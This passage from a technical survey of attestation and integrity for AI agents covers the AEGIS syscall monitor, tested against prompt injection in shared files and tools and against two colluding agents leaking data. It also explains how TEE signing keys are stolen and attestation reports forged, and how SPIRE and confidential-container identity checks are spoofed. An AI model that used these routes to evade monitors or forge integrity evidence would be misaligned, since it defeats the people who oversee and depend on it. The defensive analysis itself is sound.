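2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.
3. On each machine, a monitor records six kinds of system call, including those that open files, connect to the network and start programs. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel.
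4. Every second, the monitor signs a record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile.
5. Depending on the violation, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert, because the two could be passing stolen data along.

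The researchers tested four attacks on a single server with 256 processor cores, not on a whole supercomputer. In three of them, they planted instructions in a shared data file, a temporary folder or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to steal data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median delay was about half a second because the researchers started each attack halfway through the one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds.

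By the time AEGIS detected an attack, a median of 50 to 519 bytes had left the machine, depending on the attack. AEGIS would suit the booking agent less well than a genomics project, because 50 bytes is very little scientific data but enough for a card number, expiry date and security code.

There is little evidence on accuracy. AEGIS raised no alerts in a test of 42 harmless actions from six workflows. By the formula used earlier for tampering trials, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 8.4%, even if those actions were a random sample of what agents do. Li and colleagues themselves say the result doesn't rule out false alarms.

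The researchers also replayed the four attacks with parts of AEGIS turned off. Removing any one of the data limits, the sensitive-file check, the comparison between agents or the list of known injection phrases caused AEGIS to miss one attack. The phrase list is off by default, so with default settings AEGIS would have missed the compromised tool in this test, although other rules caught that attack on the real server. The close match between the four checks and the four attacks suggests that the researchers designed them together. The test doesn't show how AEGIS would do against an attacker who had read the profile. Among the alternatives the researchers tried, network filtering, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two attacks, and a monitor that looked at each agent separately caught none.

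The overhead looks modest. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the one-second setting. Opening files in a continuous loop took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer, but real jobs also do other work, so they should slow down less. In simulations, the total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4% with 500.

### Whether a record of behaviour proves integrity

One could object that AEGIS is an ordinary monitoring system that signs its logs, not a form of attestation. When a measurement matches its reference value, the verifier knows exactly which software the machine loaded. A clean record from AEGIS shows only that no recorded action broke the profile. A different agent could produce the same record, and so could a hijacked one that stayed within the profile. On this view, calling AEGIS "attestation" could lead customers to expect too much.

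Li and colleagues answer that they deliberately changed what they attest, because a hijacked agent would pass even a perfect check of its code. Such a check therefore can't establish whether the agent is still doing its job. They present AEGIS as an addition to platform attestation rather than a replacement. They also distinguish it from systems that guess whether an action is suspicious. The profile either permits an action or doesn't, so an attacker can't get a forbidden file permitted by disguising the request.

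This answer explains convincingly why behaviour needs checking, but is less convincing about how much certainty the check provides. Comparing an action with a rule is exact, but choosing rules that fit the job takes judgement, and a language model may have chosen them. Li and colleagues concede that an action doesn't count as a violation if the profile omits the rule against it.

Behavioural evidence also depends on the integrity checks it is supposed to go beyond. AEGIS assumes that the kernel, monitor and job scheduler are trustworthy, and a rootkit could hide a network connection from the monitor. If the monitor ran in an attested TEE, the hardware report would therefore also have to cover the kernel and the profile.

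*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists a more demanding kind of behavioural attestation as an open problem. It would prove that an authorised person had approved each action. According to the survey, adapting TEEs to this is likely to be difficult, because language models need a lot of memory, produce partly random output and deliver it piece by piece. For the booking agent, such a proof would link every charge to a request from the customer. It would expose a payment that nobody had asked for, but if the customer had written only "book me somewhere nice", the proof might also cover the hotel's most expensive suite.

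## Attacks on the hardware that signs the reports

All the checks described so far assume that only genuine hardware can sign an attestation report. Breaking into one TEE lets an attacker read or alter what runs there, such as one copy of the booking agent and its customers' card numbers. Stealing the key that signs a machine's reports is much more serious, because the attacker can then forge them. They copy in the approved measurement, the approved initdata hash and the customer's nonce, add the hash of their own connection key, and sign the result. The agent can then run on an ordinary laptop with its guardrail deleted. The customer's verifier will accept the report because every field has the expected value and the certificates lead back to the chip maker.

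A key stolen from one machine can endanger services running on others, because many verifiers accept any genuine chip with current firmware. A thief with one key could impersonate both the booking company and a hospital. Several defences rely on the chip maker's certificate, which ties the key to one chip. A verifier that accepts only certain chips will reject the thief's reports unless the key came from one of them.

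Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 broke the protections around such keys or around the memory that holds them.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Platforms | What the researchers obtained | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A key that signs SGX reports | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | Out of scope |
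| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | On Intel, a key for forging any report; on AMD, a program's own signing key | Out of scope, no fix planned |
| Root seed extraction | Administrator's control of the machine and its firmware | No special equipment | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | The secret behind all of a chip's signing keys | No action on the extraction itself |

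### WireTap and Battering RAM

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, which it reaches over wires called the memory bus. A TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor. The three physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Intel (2025) describes how both can expose the keys of SGX, an Intel technology that protects part of a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The Intel enclaves that sign and certify TDX reports normally run in SGX, so SGX also matters for confidential VMs.

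The WireTap attack steals the key that signs the reports by reading traffic on the memory bus without altering it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed to steal the key at under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers used the stolen key to join Secret Network's test network with a forged report, and the network then sent them the secret that its approved machines share.

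Battering RAM also alters signals on the bus. It follows BadRAM, an attack that needed $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. BadRAM made a memory module report more capacity than it had, so that two addresses pointed to the same memory location and an attacker could reach protected data through the second, unprotected address. AMD responded with a start-up check for such duplicate addresses, and Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report shows whether the check was completed.

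The check is reliable only if memory that behaves correctly at start-up continues to do so. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers describing the Battering RAM interposer as "behaving transparently during startup and passing all trust checks". It begins redirecting addresses later, after the report has recorded a successful check. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where most of the researchers work.

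### Why encrypted memory can reveal a key

Current server TEEs use deterministic memory encryption. The result depends on a secret key, the memory address and the data:

stored value = encrypt(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the stored value is the same both times. An alternative is to include a counter that increases with every write:

stored value = encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

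Suppose the booking agent keeps a note of whether a customer has reached the monthly spending limit. With invented two-digit values, the memory bus might carry the following:

| Write | Limit reached? | Stored value without a counter | Stored value with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 4f | 4f |
| 2 | Yes | a2 | 81 |
| 3 | No | 4f | c6 |

Without a counter, an observer who knows that the first encrypted value meant "no" can recognise that the third does too, without breaking the encryption. Signing software has the same weakness because it repeatedly looks up values in a small table, and which value it looks up depends on the private key. An observer who recognises the values can work out the key. Programmers often write such software so that its timing reveals nothing about the key, but this doesn't hide the repeated values.

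An attacker who can also write to memory could put 4f back after the second write. The processor would decrypt it as "no", and the agent would keep spending. To detect this kind of replay, the processor needs a check value for the data and a protected record of the latest counter, and current server memory encryption has neither.

SGX on desktop processors had stronger protection, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel's server version covers up to a terabyte. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of protection to this expansion. The designers assumed that few people would be able to tap a server's memory bus, but the equipment is now cheap enough to make that assumption much less safe.

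### TEE.fail and forged TDX reports

Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025. It was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment would cost around $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using simple soldering tools.

On an Intel server, the researchers extracted the key that Intel's certifying enclave uses to vouch for other signing keys. They could then certify their own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no TEE. The server had Intel's highest verification status, "UpToDate", so requiring the latest patches would not have stopped the attack. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, one forged TDX report had nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's checks with this status. A verifier that compared the measurements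 with reference values would have rejected that report, but an attacker would copy the reference values into the forged report.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attacker also has to control the operating system kernel. That makes the attack harder for a passing technician but not for an operator, who already administers the machine. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier's post and about 15 according to the Ritual survey, and either would be short enough for a maintenance visit.

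A forged processor report also defeats GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer, while running workloads outside any TEE, including a front end for a language model. The attack works without breaking the GPU because only the attested software in the confidential VM ties a GPU to that VM, and an attacker who can forge the processor's report doesn't have to run that software. A company that promised to run a model privately could read every prompt this way.

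The result on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. The researchers extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential VM, not the key that signs attestation reports. Their own summary doesn't report extracting AMD's attestation keys, although Unmitigated Risk lists them among the keys that TEE.fail extracts. A stolen program key can still cause serious harm. For example, an attacker who extracted the booking agent's connection key could use it for the relay attacks on attested TLS.

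Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. Intel assigned no vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM because it had stated in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out mitigations. Intel has told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption, so servers already in use will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

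### Extracting AMD's root seed with software

The fourth attack doesn't require opening the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which many servers allow through a remote management controller. SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from an operator with this kind of access.

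AMD's versioned keys were a response to an earlier failure. Before SEV-SNP, each chip signed reports with one unchanging key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key, and sign reports that claimed to come from the newest firmware. SEV-SNP replaced the single key with a chain of seeds. In simplified form:

seed for version 254 = hash(seed for version 255)

seed for version 253 = hash(seed for version 254)

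The root seed serves as version 255, and each hash produces the seed for the version below it, down to version 0. When the chip starts, its permanent boot code hashes the root seed until it reaches the installed firmware's version, then gives the firmware only that seed. Old firmware can't sign as a newer version because nobody can run the hash backwards. This protection works only while the root seed stays secret.

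The first of two protections that failed on Milan was the firmware's signature. AMD signed the encrypted file instead of the decrypted program, so anyone who could interfere with the decryption could run a program that AMD had never signed. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 with few details, and raised the firmware's version number so that the vulnerable firmware would receive only an old seed. Shen and Qin consider that repair sound by itself.

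The other failure made the repair useless by exposing the root seed, which is stored in fuses, tiny components that the manufacturer sets permanently. AMD had stopped software on the secure processor from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, and the researchers found that write access was enough to learn the seed.

A thief with the root seed can compute the chip's key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released, and so can forge a report that meets any minimum version the customer's verifier sets. Updating the firmware doesn't help against a dishonest operator either, because AMD can't change the permanent boot code and the chip will still accept the old firmware. Switching to the keys AMD issues to cloud providers probably wouldn't help, since the chip's own key protects them in transit. The safest choice for a customer who distrusts the operator is to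 reject all reports from this generation of chips.

On 12 May 2026, AMD published a bulletin about the firmware flaw, which the researchers call MilanLaunchy. A Linux news report, *AMD & Intel Roll Out New Linux Updates For Today's Patch Tuesday*, said newer firmware had already corrected it. That helps someone who owns the server and keeps it updated, but the booking agent's operator could reinstall the old firmware.

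The researchers had reported the seed extraction separately in April. AMD replied that no action was necessary because an attacker would first have to exploit the older flaw. This is unconvincing because the older flaw is permanent in every Milan chip, and the researchers had just shown that it can be exploited.

### Later flaws and fixes

AMD's newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, so the MilanLaunchy flaw doesn't affect them. Shen and Qin demonstrated the fuse weakness only on Milan. If newer chips had the same weakness, any flaw that let an attacker run code on the secure processor might expose their root seeds too.

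In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed another such flaw, which could let a local administrator gain access to the chip's internal network and possibly run code on the secure processor. AMD provided firmware fixes. In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described another way to run code on the secure processor, which Shen had reported. This attack requires physical access, which AMD considers outside its threat model, but AMD still fixed the flaw on processors from Milan to the EPYC 9005 series. AMD therefore does not limit its repairs to flaws inside its threat model. Firmware can fix this flaw, whereas the memory encryption is part of the hardware.

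Fixes appear in different parts of the report, so a verifier needs a separate check for each. For the August flaw, it should check a particular bit in the platform information. On Milan, that fix left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so checking the number alone would not show whether a machine was patched. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that AMD fixed in late 2025 with an update that does change the version number. The minimum SNP firmware version is 29 on the EPYC 7003 series, 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 on the 9005 series, so a single minimum for all AMD machines would reject patched ones or accept vulnerable ones.

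### When physical access is out of scope

The makers' position is consistent. Asad and colleagues explain that a cloud company usually both houses the hardware and runs the hypervisor. SEV-SNP is designed for customers who trust the company not to tamper with the hardware but don't trust its hypervisor. Asad and colleagues think the memory bus attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. But how useful the guarantee is to the booking agent's customer depends on who has physical control of the machine.

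At a large cloud provider, it is fairly safe to assume that nobody will physically tamper with a server. The Ritual survey describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. Someone would have to bring in an interposer, fit it to a server and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This is a good reason to doubt that the company itself would plan an attack, but a weaker reason to doubt that a bribed employee would carry one out, because the employee wouldn't bear most of the loss.

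A government could also compel the provider to help in secret. The Ritual engineer cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that the recipient is forbidden to reveal. The government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters can demand records, but that is very different from ordering a provider to attack a TEE. The engineer makes the broader and more persuasive point that a provider forced to cooperate could act through its firmware or network, without anyone touching the server.

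A small hosting company may be just as honest but have fewer guards. OVH and OpenMetal, for example, rent out servers with Intel TDX. When the engineer surveyed them in 2026, neither signed a statement identifying the machines under its control, so a report from one of their servers looked the same as a report from a server in an attacker's possession. The customer has to trust the physical security of a building that the report doesn't identify.

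The makers' guarantee fails when the operator is the suspect, which is when the customer needs it most. The booking company could buy one used server, extract its key, and use it to sign false reports for an altered agent running on any machine. The customer couldn't verify a promise to use a reputable cloud, because an ordinary report contains no evidence of the machine's location.

Many blockchain networks had this problem, because they let any machine with a valid report join and used TEEs to avoid trusting its operator. Chuang and colleagues attacked several such systems, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions. They showed that a malicious operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users. Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had used a non-production copy in a lab and that the attack didn't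 apply to the real system. The reply is reasonable, since BuilderNet admits only approved operators, but BuilderNet's safety therefore depends on that approval as well as on attestation. According to the Ritual survey, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had extra controls on who could join or added them.

### Proving that a machine is in a data centre

Rezabek and colleagues propose to add the missing evidence about location. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance, combines the chip maker's signature with one from the cloud provider:

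1. A TPM, either a physical chip or a virtual one that the provider runs, records how the machine started. The provider's certificate identifies the TPM as its own.
2. The confidential VM obtains a TDX report, which records many of the same start-up steps in MRTD and the run-time registers.
3. The verifier checks both signatures and the link between the two sets of evidence, including whether the corresponding measurements agree.

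The design is meant to detect an attacker who combines a TDX report from a machine at home with a TPM statement from a rented cloud server. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and proved the design secure in a formal model. The proof assumes that the cloud provider can be trusted to guard the hardware, so the design would protect the booking agent's customer from the booking company but not from Google. The design also needs run-time registers, which AMD's own reports don't have.

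The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of the same name, runs a registry that links chip identifiers to known locations. It plans three levels of checks: the first has people inspect the machines, the second adds TPM evidence of the kind that Rezabek and colleagues describe, and the third involves continuous monitoring. When the Ritual engineer reviewed the project in 2026, only the human inspections were operating, and the public couldn't yet search the registry. *TEE Anchor* adds that each new entry needs a majority vote of the members. Independent witnesses would be valuable when the operator is the suspect, but an inspection shows only where a machine was on the day of the visit, and someone could move or open it afterward.

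### Lists of known machines

An organisation can more simply sign a list of the chips it controls, so that a verifier accepts a report only if it comes from a chip on the list. A report signed with the key the thief took from a used server would fail this test, even though its signature was genuine. If the thief put a listed chip's identifier in the forged report, the signature would not match that chip's certificate.

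Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. The owner of a server signs a certificate that contains the processor's identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in Intel's own certificate. The Ritual survey found the tools for this still missing earlier in 2026, but *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel was distributing them with its attestation software by September. The owner can also reset the processor to give it a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply. Resetting would help a host that buys used servers and can't know whether a previous owner took the servers' keys.

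Intel's scheme covers only Intel hardware. AMD's provider-specific signing keys similarly show which cloud provider obtained them, but AMD appears to offer them only to cloud providers. The *TEE Anchor* prototype covers chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, using ordinary certificates that any organisation can issue. Checking a certificate added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of an Intel report. A TPM signature takes 300 to 550 milliseconds in the design by Rezabek and colleagues. Either delay would be acceptable if the customer checked once per session.

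Some cloud services already sign a statement of this kind. Amazon's signature on a Nitro Enclave document identifies Amazon as the operator, and Microsoft certifies the virtual TPMs of its confidential VMs. Google's ordinary confidential VMs had no such signature at the time of the Ritual survey, but Confidential Space tokens have one. The booking company could therefore use Confidential Space to give customers evidence that its agent runs in a Google data centre. Customers would have to trust Google's physical security, but with Confidential Space they already rely on Google for the virtual TPM and the attestation service.

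The organisation that signs the list should have physical control of the machines and no interest in cheating the customer. If the booking company signed a list of servers in its own office, the list would keep out strangers' machines but would give the customer no protection from the company itself.

### Revocation and newer hardware

Chip makers can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, but someone has to discover the theft first. A forged report can look exactly like a genuine one, and the server that lost the key may keep working normally. Once the theft is discovered, the owner has to tell the maker and wait for it to act. *TEE Anchor* lets the organisation revoke its own endorsement in the meantime, which would probably be faster. Verifiers would still need to fetch the updated revocation list, and that check is optional in the prototype.

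Revocation is harder when every chip of a generation has the same flaw. AMD could revoke the Milan chips whose root seeds it knew were stolen, but it couldn't identify other compromised chips. Revoking the whole generation would also cut off honest operators.

Newer hardware helps only partly so far. Intel recommends a memory integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, to counter attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. Integrity checks detect altered data, so they wouldn't stop an attacker who only reads the bus, and TEE.fail succeeded on a fifth-generation Xeon. AMD's recent processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it directly from the bus.

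A complete fix would need memory encryption that never repeats a stored value, detects replay, and is fast and scalable enough for servers. Chuang and colleagues consider this an open research problem. The Trustless TEE Initiative is instead developing open chip designs and signing keys that the chip regenerates from tiny variations in its own silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy the key. The Ritual engineer describes the signing component alone as a four-year programme.

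## Attacks on container identity and the metadata behind it

The booking agent's payment provider may never ask for a hardware report. In many clusters, programs identify themselves to one another with certificates from the operator's own software, which chooses each certificate based on the container's metadata. An attacker who can make this software misidentify a container gets a genuine certificate in the booking agent's name without attacking the processor.

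### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a container

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs names and short-lived certificates, so that developers don't have to put long-lived passwords in containers. SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. It has a central server that signs the certificates and a program on each node, the SPIRE agent. (Like the Kata agent, it contains no language model.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program gets its certificate:

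1. An administrator registers an entry on the server. It contains a name and the properties, or selectors, that a program must have to receive that name.
2. The SPIRE agent proves to the server which node it runs on, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider or a key in a TPM. The server sends it the entries for that node and signs certificates for them in advance.
3. A program on the node asks the SPIRE agent for a certificate. It needs no password.
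4. The SPIRE agent asks the node's kernel which process is calling, works out which container the process belongs to, and gets the metadata of that container's pod from the kubelet.
5. If the process has every selector in an entry, the SPIRE agent gives it the matching certificate and private key.

Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives the example of a payment service that must match four selectors: it must run on a certain group of cloud machines, in the right namespace, under the right service account (the account a pod uses in Kubernetes), and from an image with a given ID. Certificates last one hour by default, so a stolen key soon stops working.

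SPIRE's developers call steps 2 and 4 "attestation", but the result is very different from a hardware report. In a hardware report, the signature covers a hash of the loaded software, and the operator can't change that hash. In SPIRE, the description of the process comes from the operator's kernel and kubelet, and the operator's server signs only a name. A customer can't tell from the certificate which selectors the entry required, or whether they included an image digest. Even when SPIRE uses a TPM, the TPM's key identifies the node, not the program.

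### The Unit 42 experiment

In 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how much step 4 depends on the node. Linux sorts processes into control groups to limit their memory and processor time. Each container has its own group, whose path contains the container and pod identifiers. The SPIRE agent reads this path to identify the calling container. But the root user, who fully controls the node, can choose which group a process belongs to.

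The researchers registered an identity for one pod in a Kubernetes cluster. They first requested it from a process on the node outside the pod, and the SPIRE agent denied the request. They then used root access to make the process look like part of the pod, repeated the request, and received a signed token with the pod's identity. They could have presented this token to any service that trusted the pod. They also built a tool that does the same for every container on a node, so that defenders can see what an intruder would gain.

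Unit 42 had not observed anyone using the technique in a real attack. An outsider would first need root access to the node, for example through a flaw that lets a program escape from its container. The operator already has root access, so this requirement does not protect a customer who distrusts the operator.

SPIRE's developers already knew about this kind of threat. Vega's assessment lists identity theft among the attacks and container escape among the attacker's possible capabilities. Unit 42 also says that every machine-identity system assumes the node can be trusted, so this is probably not a bug SPIRE could patch. Some descriptions of SPIFFE omit that assumption. In *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, Avirneni (2025) writes that compromised build machines "can no longer impersonate privileged identities". That may be true if the attacker is confined to one container,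 but it is false if the attacker has root on the node.

The server limits the damage by sending each SPIRE agent only the entries for its own node. The one-hour certificate lifetime helps less, since an attacker who keeps root access can request another certificate.

Freezing the booking agent's "v3-on" label with an admission policy and pinning its image by digest would not have stopped the attack. Once the attacker's process appears to belong to the booking agent's pod, the SPIRE agent looks up that pod, finds the correct label and digest, and attributes them to the attacker's process. More selectors wouldn't help, because most of them come from the same pod's record. The user ID comes from the process itself, but an attacker with root can choose that too.

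### Who can forge each selector

The choice of selectors still matters against attackers without root. The table lists common ones, roughly from the easiest to forge to the hardest.

| Selector | Who could give the wrong program the right value |
|---|---|
| User number of the process | Anyone who can start a container as that user |
| Pod label or pod annotation | Anyone who can create or update a pod |
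| Container label in Docker | Whoever starts the container |
| Image tag | Anyone who can move the tag in the registry |
| Namespace and service account | Anyone who can create pods in that namespace |
| Signer of the image | Whoever controls the signing identity, usually the build system |
| Image digest | Nobody without root on the node |

An entry with several selectors is as hard to satisfy as the hardest of them. Unit 42's test entry used only the namespace and service account, so a colleague who could create pods in that namespace could have obtained the identity without hacking anything. Adding the image digest would have prevented this. But a digest doesn't cover launch settings, so the same colleague could start the genuine booking agent with its guardrail off and still receive the agent's certificate.

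Labels become more dangerous when a system builds a program's name from them. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, the documentation of a commercial identity product, gives an example that takes the name from a container label. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation*, which describes a competing product, gives one that takes it from the pod label "app". Teleport's example also requires signed statements about the image, either build provenance together with a security scan, or a sign-off from the security team. Even so, someone who could relabel a pod running any image that meets this rule could apparently give it the booking agent's name. An administrator can avoid this by registering a fixed name for each image digest, but must then update the entry with every release.

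### Policy bypasses in confidential containers

Putting each pod in its own confidential VM should take this power away from the node's root user. The VM has its own kernel, and the Kata agent checks the host's requests against the policy in initdata. Published advisories describe several ways to bypass that check.

The most serious one let the host overwrite files inside the VM. The host has to copy in some files, such as settings, so the generated policy allowed copying into one shared directory. The policy checked each file's destination but ignored symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location. The host could put a link in the shared directory and use it to write elsewhere. Solar Designer (2026) published the details in *CVE-2026-41326* together with the patch. An operator could have replaced the booking agent's guardrail with a program that approves every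 payment, without changing the image digest, launch measurement or initdata hash.

The flaw affected Kata Containers from version 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 and Confidential Containers from 0.9.0 until the fix in 0.20.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026), the US government's record. Contrast had the same problem before version 1.19.1, and GitLab's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026) describes the effect there as "a full guest takeover". The patch adds three rules for symbolic links:

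- The host may not place a link directly in the shared directory, only in a folder below it.
- A link may not point upwards to a parent folder.
- A link must give its target relative to its own location.

Ordinary Kubernetes settings and secrets still meet these rules. The patch changes both the policy generator and the Kata agent, so a patched pod should have a new initdata hash and a new launch measurement. Verifiers must reject the old values, or the operator can keep starting the vulnerable version with a valid report.

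In August 2026, *CVE-2026-77176* (Huber, 2026) disclosed another gap in the generated policies, which checked a new container's mounts and storage too loosely. The host could therefore mount paths over sensitive locations or supply its own content. The developers fixed this in version 4.1.0 by no longer accepting storage meant for downloading images as a match for a mount.

A strict policy can't block requests that the Kata agent doesn't check against it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, two memory-management requests skipped the policy check in versions before 4.0.0. The host could use them to slow the workload down, but not to read its memory or run code. The memory-management feature was also off by default, so this flaw was much less serious than the other two.

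### Metadata from the host and the image

A 2025 flaw in Contrast started with accurate, unchangeable image metadata. An image's configuration can declare a directory where the developer expects the program to write data. GitLab's *GHSA-phhq-63jg-fp7r* (2025) explains that the host could write any files it liked into that directory if Contrast ran on a physical server and the pod's description mounted nothing there. The image digest covered the declaration, but not the files the host added later. OSV's *GHSA-phhq-63jg-fp7r* (2025) rates the severity as low, at 3.5 out of 10, but the flaw would have been serious for the booking company if the directory held the guardrail's rules.

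GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* lists other cases in which Contrast relied on data from the host. A malicious host could supply an encrypted disk whose header made the VM encrypt its secrets with a key the attacker knew, because nothing authenticated the header. The host could also put code in the tables that describe the virtual hardware to Linux, and the guest's kernel would run it. In a third flaw, Contrast matched registry addresses by their endings, so it could send the login details for "ghcr.io" to "evilghcr.io".

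Attackers can also target the verifier. Before version 0.15.0, Trustee, the verifier that Confidential Containers usually uses, let any client change its attestation policy because it didn't check who was making the request. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61779* rates this flaw 8.7 out of 10. An attacker could have told Trustee to accept an agent without a guardrail, which is far easier than forging a report for an agent that has one. GitLab's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025) describes a subtler problem in Contrast's Coordinator. An attacker could restart a Coordinator with an approved manifest but a secret seed of the attacker's choosing. A workload owner whose traffic went to this Coordinator could accept it if they set a new manifest without comparing the Coordinator's root certificate with the previous one. Contrast's command-line tool skipped that comparison by default.

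An annotation can give its author control of the node. Before version 3.31.0, Kata's default configuration accepted a pod annotation that added options to the program that shares files between the host and the VM. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, records that someone with permission to create pods could use this to read and write any file on the host. GitHub scored the flaw 5.8 out of 10 and NIST scored it 9.9, using different versions of the severity scale. The higher score seems more accurate for a cluster that uses SPIRE, since an attacker who gained root this way could collect the identities of the other containers on the node. The flaw was fixed in Kata, and freezing the annotation after the pod's creation would not have prevented the attack.

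### Checking signatures before issuing a certificate

One defence is to make a certificate depend on who signed the container's image. SPIRL's software checks the image's signature. By default, it also checks the image's provenance, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced the image.

SPIRL's check doesn't block anything by itself, though. If an image has no valid signature, or the software can't reach the public signature log, the program can still get a certificate, but without the attributes that identify the signer. SPIRL chose this so that an outage of the log wouldn't cut every program off from its credentials. To block these programs, the administrator has to write a rule that requires those attributes. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a stricter, still experimental check in SPIRE that denies certificates to programs from unsigned images.

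None of this stops the Unit 42 attack. SPIRL finds the container through the same control-group path the researchers falsified, so it would verify the signature on the victim's image. Teleport's central server evaluates the signatures, which prevents a compromised node from approving a bad one. But the server relies on a program on the node to identify the running image, and someone with root could presumably make that program report the booking agent's image instead of their own.

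### Provenance for agent descriptions

AI agents often share an agent card, a document that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. Rossoctl, open-source software that manages AI agents on Kubernetes, already used SPIRE to check which program was presenting a card. Red Hat's developers, who work on Rossoctl, noticed that this check doesn't protect the card's content. An attacker who could edit the card where the cluster stores it could redirect requests or insert malicious tool descriptions, and the program's certificate would remain valid.

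Their remedy is for the build system to sign the card. It gets a signing certificate that lasts only minutes, signs the card together with the source repository and the exact version of the code, and records the signature in a public log. It then discards the signing key so that no one can steal it later. Before the cluster activates the card, Rossoctl checks the signature, the log entry, and whether the signer is the expected build process.

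An administrator can first run these checks in an audit mode that only logs failures. Even with enforcement on, Rossoctl accepts cards without a build signature to keep older agents working. An attacker who can replace a signed card could probably replace it with an unsigned one, and only someone who checked the card's status would notice. The exception makes sense during a migration, but an operator should remove it afterwards.

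A valid build signature also doesn't show that the card is true. Red Hat acknowledges that neither the build signature nor the run-time identity proves an agent has the skills it claims. If the booking company wrote "guardrail version 3: on" in the card and its build system signed the card, the claim would be no more reliable than the same words in an image label.

### Hardened nodes and separate machines

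Unit 42 recommends restricting who has root, forbidding containers with special privileges or access to the host, and relying less on weak selectors. It also tells organisations to assume that an intruder with root on a node has every identity on it.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies similar advice to AI agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The framework assumes that a hidden instruction has already given an attacker full control of the agent. Each agent therefore gets its own identity and few permissions, and runs the code it writes in a temporary sandbox without credentials. Each sandbox uses either gVisor, which intercepts the program's requests to the kernel and handles them itself, or a Kata VM. This should make it much harder for a hijacked agent to reach root on the node, although the paper reports no measurements. The design relies on the node's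 kernel and the software that runs containers, so it protects an honest operator from the agent but doesn't help a customer who suspects the operator.

For that customer, the better defence is a separate confidential VM for each container, with the identity check inside it. Edera, which sells isolated VMs for containers, explains in *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* that the usual one SPIRE agent per node doesn't fit such VMs, because their processes don't share the node's kernel. If the SPIRE agent ran inside the confidential VM, root on the host couldn't move a process into one of the VM's control groups. The SPIRE server could also require a hardware report before issuing a certificate, as Contrast's Coordinator does.

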